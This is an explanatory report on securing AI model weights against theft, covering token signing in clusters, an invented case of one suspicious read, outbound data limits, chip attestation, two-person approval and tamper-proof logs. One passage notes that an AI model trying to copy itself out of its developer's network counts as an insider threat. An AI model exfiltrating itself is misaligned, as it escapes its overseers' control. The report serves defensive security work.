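People should account for very few reads of the weights. RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations. At SL3, which protects against criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the developer cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this was unnecessary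 or impractical.

### How a program gets its token

A program can't answer a phone prompt, so it usually gets its token from the system that started it. Developers run most jobs on clusters, which are groups of servers under one control program. With Kubernetes, a widely used open-source control program, the sequence is roughly this:

1. An engineer or an automatic schedule asks the cluster to run a job under a particular service account.
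2. The cluster picks a server and starts the job there.
3. The cluster signs a short-lived JSON Web Token that names the service account, and puts it where the job can read it.
4. If the weights are in a cloud company's storage, the job sends this token to the cloud's token service, which checks the signature with the cluster's public key.
5. The token service gives the job a temporary cloud credential.
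6. The job reads the weights with that credential, and the storage service logs the account name.

A program on a rented cloud machine can often get a credential more directly, by requesting one from an internal address that only that machine can reach. The cloud grants the request because it came from that machine, so an intruder who can run a program there can often get a credential too.

Kubernetes can tie a token to one running job and reject it once the job ends. But the cloud's token service normally makes a stateless check in step 4, so it may keep accepting the token until the token expires.

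Several signing keys therefore matter to anyone relying on the storage log:

| Key | Who holds it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster's service-account key | The developer, or the cloud company if it runs the cluster | Forge a token for any program in that cluster |
| The cloud's own token keys | The cloud company | Impersonate accounts across the cloud, depending on how narrowly each key applies |
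| The staff identity provider's key | The developer or its login supplier | Appear as any employee, including one who can start jobs or approve access |

An intruder with the cluster's key can forge the token in step 3 and receive a genuine credential in step 5. To detect the forgery, investigators have to compare the cloud's record of the exchange with the cluster's records of the tokens it issued. The cluster may have no such records, because administrators often have to turn that logging on. Several large clouds also don't log reads of stored files by default.

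### An invented case: one read too many

The company, people and figures in this example are invented. A developer has a model with 1 trillion parameters and stores each one in 2 bytes, so the weights take up 2 terabytes. Every day, 400 servers load all the weights from storage under a service account called "serving".

The storage log for one Sunday contains 401 full reads, one more than the expected 400. The extra read adds 0.25% to the day's total, which nobody would notice from the volume alone. If 5% of the servers crash and reload on a typical day, those reloads add 20 reads. A thief could be even less conspicuous by taking a twentieth of the files on each of 20 days.

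The extra read stands out only because of its address. At 03:12 the weights went to a machine in the research part of the network, where no server answers users. The record is also labeled "novak-release", apparently after T. Novak, the engineer who launched the current version of the service. The program that reads the files supplies this label, so the label is weaker evidence than the account name.

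There are four main explanations. Someone may have been testing the service on a research machine. Novak may have been copying the weights. An intruder may have stolen a token from one of the 400 servers, or forged one with the cluster's key.

| Evidence | Ordinary job | Insider | Stolen token | Forged token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuance records | The cluster issued a token for the test | The cluster issued a token for a job that Novak started | The cluster issued the token to a real server | The cluster has no record, though the cloud may have logged the exchange |
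| Job schedule | A test, with a request explaining it | A job with no good reason, perhaps disguised as a test | Only the real server's job | No job, or a real one whose name the forger copied |
| Machine identity | A research machine assigned to the test | A machine Novak can use | Usually not the server that received the token | A machine to which the cluster gave no such token |
| Network flow | 2 terabytes to the machine and little afterwards | 2 terabytes to the machine, then a transfer out or a copy to a drive | 2 terabytes to the machine, then a transfer out | 2 terabytes to the machine, then a transfer out |
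| Novak's whereabouts | Anywhere, because the test can run unattended | Anywhere, if Novak scheduled the job in advance | No connection with the read | No connection with the read |

Novak's whereabouts are almost useless here, because Novak could have been asleep under any of the four explanations.

Log matching is more manageable for weights than for employee logins. The 400 servers make 146,000 reads a year. If each read needs a new token and the cluster's log keeps 99.9% of issuance records, about 146 legitimate reads a year will have no matching record. That is roughly three a week, few enough for staff to investigate each one.

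An ordinary test and an insider's theft can use the same machine and leave the same issuance record. To tell them apart, investigators have to find out whether anyone needed the test and where the data went afterwards. They should also examine Novak's laptop before accusing Novak.

The insider could also be an AI system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's network as a distinct kind of insider threat. If such a model runs jobs under a service account, its token may be genuine. The account name would then identify the right program but not show whether a person had asked for the read.

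If the investigators find no issuance record, no scheduled test and no sign that Novak started anything, a forged token is the best explanation. They should still check whether the cluster lost any records that night. They also won't know yet whether the intruder got the weights out.

### How much data left

The read moved the weights from one machine to another inside the developer's network. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could send all 2 terabytes out of that network in about 27 minutes, probably before anyone looked at the 03:12 entry. If the developer limits outbound data to 1 gigabyte an hour, the same transfer would take about 83 days.

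The limit on outbound data works without identifying the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whichever method they used. With a counter on the outbound cable, investigators can also calculate the maximum loss, even if every name in the access log is false.

But 83 days is too optimistic, because a thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will shorten each number to 4 bits, which would reduce this model to 500 gigabytes, and it could still work well. Part of a model may also be useful, and thieves may find other ways to shrink the file. RAND therefore suggests treating the weights as no more than a tenth of their stored size, here 200 gigabytes.

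| What the thief takes | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabyte an hour | At 5% of the stored size a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 83 days | 20 years |
| A 4-bit copy, 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 21 days | 5 years |
| A tenth of the stored size, 200 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | 8 days | 2 years |

The last column uses RAND's example limit for SL4, the level meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state groups. If a developer applied the 5% to the reduced size of 200 gigabytes, the limit would be ten times stricter.

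In the invented case, a limit of 1 gigabyte an hour gives the investigators about eight days from 03:12 on Sunday to find the research machine and disconnect it. They also need to check whether the intruder copied the weights to other machines or to a site with a faster connection.

If an administrator can raise the developer's limit through a web page, an intruder with a forged administrator token may be able to raise it too. RAND's SL4 therefore calls for hardware limits, such as cables with limited bandwidth.

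Per-account limits are weaker against forgery. One RAND suggestion for SL3 would let a researcher take 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts receiving this allowance. An intruder with one researcher's stolen token would need almost 42 years to remove a 4-bit copy of the invented model, but one who could forge tokens for all 50 accounts would need only ten months. A single limit on the shared cable would hold both intruders to the same total.

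The main objection to strict output limits is that a public service has to send replies. If a reply averages 2 kilobytes, a limit of 1 gigabyte an hour allows 12 million replies a day, while a limit of 5% of the stored size a year allows only about 137,000 a day. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and thought they need not interfere much with legitimate use. Others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

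Developers can reduce how much data leaves the protected area. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model answer short questions from a weaker one, which would write the full reply outside that area. Developers can also compress replies, which lets them lower the limit on outgoing data. Compression helps a thief less because weights generally don't compress as well as ordinary text.

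A thief may try to hide weights in the model's replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an intruder who works with someone outside and fully controls the server running the model. The size of the weights and the predictability of the server's work help the defender, but users normally make an enormous number of requests, which helps the intruder. A separate machine could repeat a sample of those requests and check whether its replies match the server's.

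Outbound limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. They also work less well for small files. If the 60,000 State Department emails that Storm-0558 took averaged 100 kilobytes each, they came to 6 gigabytes, which would take six hours to send under the limit in this example.

### Machines that can prove what they are

A manufacturer can put a secret key in an AI chip. When the chip starts, it measures the software it is about to run and signs the result with a protected key. Other systems can then check that the chip is real and is running approved software. This is called remote attestation, and Thiergart and colleagues require it for the chips that handle the most sensitive models.

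The developer can encrypt the stored weights and release the decryption key only to chips that pass this check. An intruder who used a forged token from another computer would then receive files they couldn't read. In the invented case, the 2 terabytes would have been useless unless the research machine had an approved chip and ran approved software.

Attestation depends on keys in the chip and on the manufacturer that certifies them, not on the cluster's signing key. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key might be able to make an ordinary computer pass as one with an approved chip. An intruder who can run a job on an approved machine may not need to fake one, although rules about which software can run there would make this attack harder.

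Current chips also fall short of the draft standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that vendors don't claim their commercial designs resist physical attacks. An intruder might also extract the weights by combining several approved operations, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

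### Two-person approval

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how employees get access to model weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person has to approve the request at the time. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone.

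Requiring a second person's approval may offer no protection if both people log in through the same identity provider. Someone with the provider's signing key could forge one token for the employee and another for the approver. The logs would then name both people even though neither had acted, and an investigator might wrongly treat the second name as confirmation of the first.

To avoid this, the system that releases the weights can check each person's security key itself, instead of accepting a token as proof that the check was done elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest splitting a secret between the two people, so that neither part works without the other. A forged token contains neither part. They also want at least one of the two people to belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

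Approving 400 server loads a day one by one is impractical, so for routine reads people can approve the software and its permissions in advance. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code and, at SL4, that there be a delay of perhaps 24 hours so that others can object. Investigators looking into the 03:12 read should therefore ask who approved the program that made it, as well as who approved the access.

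### Logs that an intruder can't change

An intruder who controls the cluster may be able to add a false issuance record or a convincing entry to the job schedule. Under RAND's SL4, monitoring logs would go to a separate network through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. The intruder could send false entries through the diode but couldn't use it to alter entries that had already arrived.

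Records from different equipment help investigators. A network switch can count the data sent to the research machine without checking any token. Power supply or door lock records may show whether a machine was running and who was in the room. If the cluster's log shows an ordinary test but the switch recorded 200 gigabytes leaving the building, the investigators should trust the switch's count until they find a fault in the switch.

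A developer can also leave a fake copy of the weights on a server that no real job uses. Any read of the fake is suspicious, whatever account name appears in the log, so investigators don't have to pick it out from hundreds of legitimate reads. RAND includes such decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work. A careful intruder who has watched the real servers will know which files they load and can avoid the fake.

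### What developers have published

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. They were designed to protect against misuse and theft by attackers other than the most capable states. Anthropic said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including central logging, decoys and limits on outbound data.

Anthropic called its outbound limits preliminary. It expected eventually to set them low enough that an intruder who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights before staff noticed. It said it also still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Outside companies that host its models must provide equivalent protections, including multi-person approval and audit logs.

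The 2025 standard did not aim to stop states that specifically targeted Anthropic. It also excluded what the company called sophisticated insiders, people who had access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. In the invented case, Novak would probably be one of them. The controls might still catch such a person, but Anthropic did not claim they would.

Anthropic has since changed the policy behind these protections. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes regular risk reports and a process for outside review. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists security, including the prevention of model theft, among the areas it needs to improve "quickly and dramatically". The 2025 document is good evidence of what the company had built by then, but weaker evidence of what it does now.

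Eleven other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

How well two-person approval and limits on outbound data protect against forged tokens depends partly on whether both approvals rely on the same signing key, and whether an administrator's token is enough to raise the outbound limit. An outsider can't learn much from a promise of these controls without those details. A developer could test both by giving a trusted team a signing key and asking it to get a dummy file the size of the model weights out of the network.

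### Could a capable state get past these controls?

The case for the controls is that a forged token would no longer be enough to steal the weights. An intruder with the cluster's key would also need an approved machine to decrypt them and a way to send hundreds of gigabytes through a connection that hardware keeps slow. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a physical limit can prevent the theft even if nobody detects the attempt. Their argument holds as long as the model is much larger than the output it has to send and the thief has no other way to get the weights out.

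A top-tier state would look for those other ways. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, and forging login credentials, as in the SolarWinds campaign, is only one example of one method. A state can place an employee, bribe or threaten one, tamper with equipment before delivery, or exploit many software flaws still unknown to the makers. If it secretly changed the software on the 400 servers, they could leak the weights even if the account names, tokens and job schedule were all genuine.

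Even complete separation from the internet can fail. Classified government networks often undergo automatic tests for unintended connections, and one expert told RAND that such connections occurred about 300 times a year. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

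RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and the task force behind the draft standard is working towards 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes protecting weights from top-tier adversaries as one of the field's hardest problems. At the extremes, some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

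The evidence suggests that these controls can defeat an intruder who has only a forged token, but nobody has shown that they would defeat a determined state. The state would still have to break several unrelated protections or spend weeks sending data, and either would give investigators more evidence than a single false name in a log.

A state might also decide it doesn't need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 report, examines the theft of the methods developers use to build better models. Someone can pass on such a method in a short conversation or a few lines of code, so limiting outbound data offers little protection. An employee who reads it on a colleague's screen may leave no access record.
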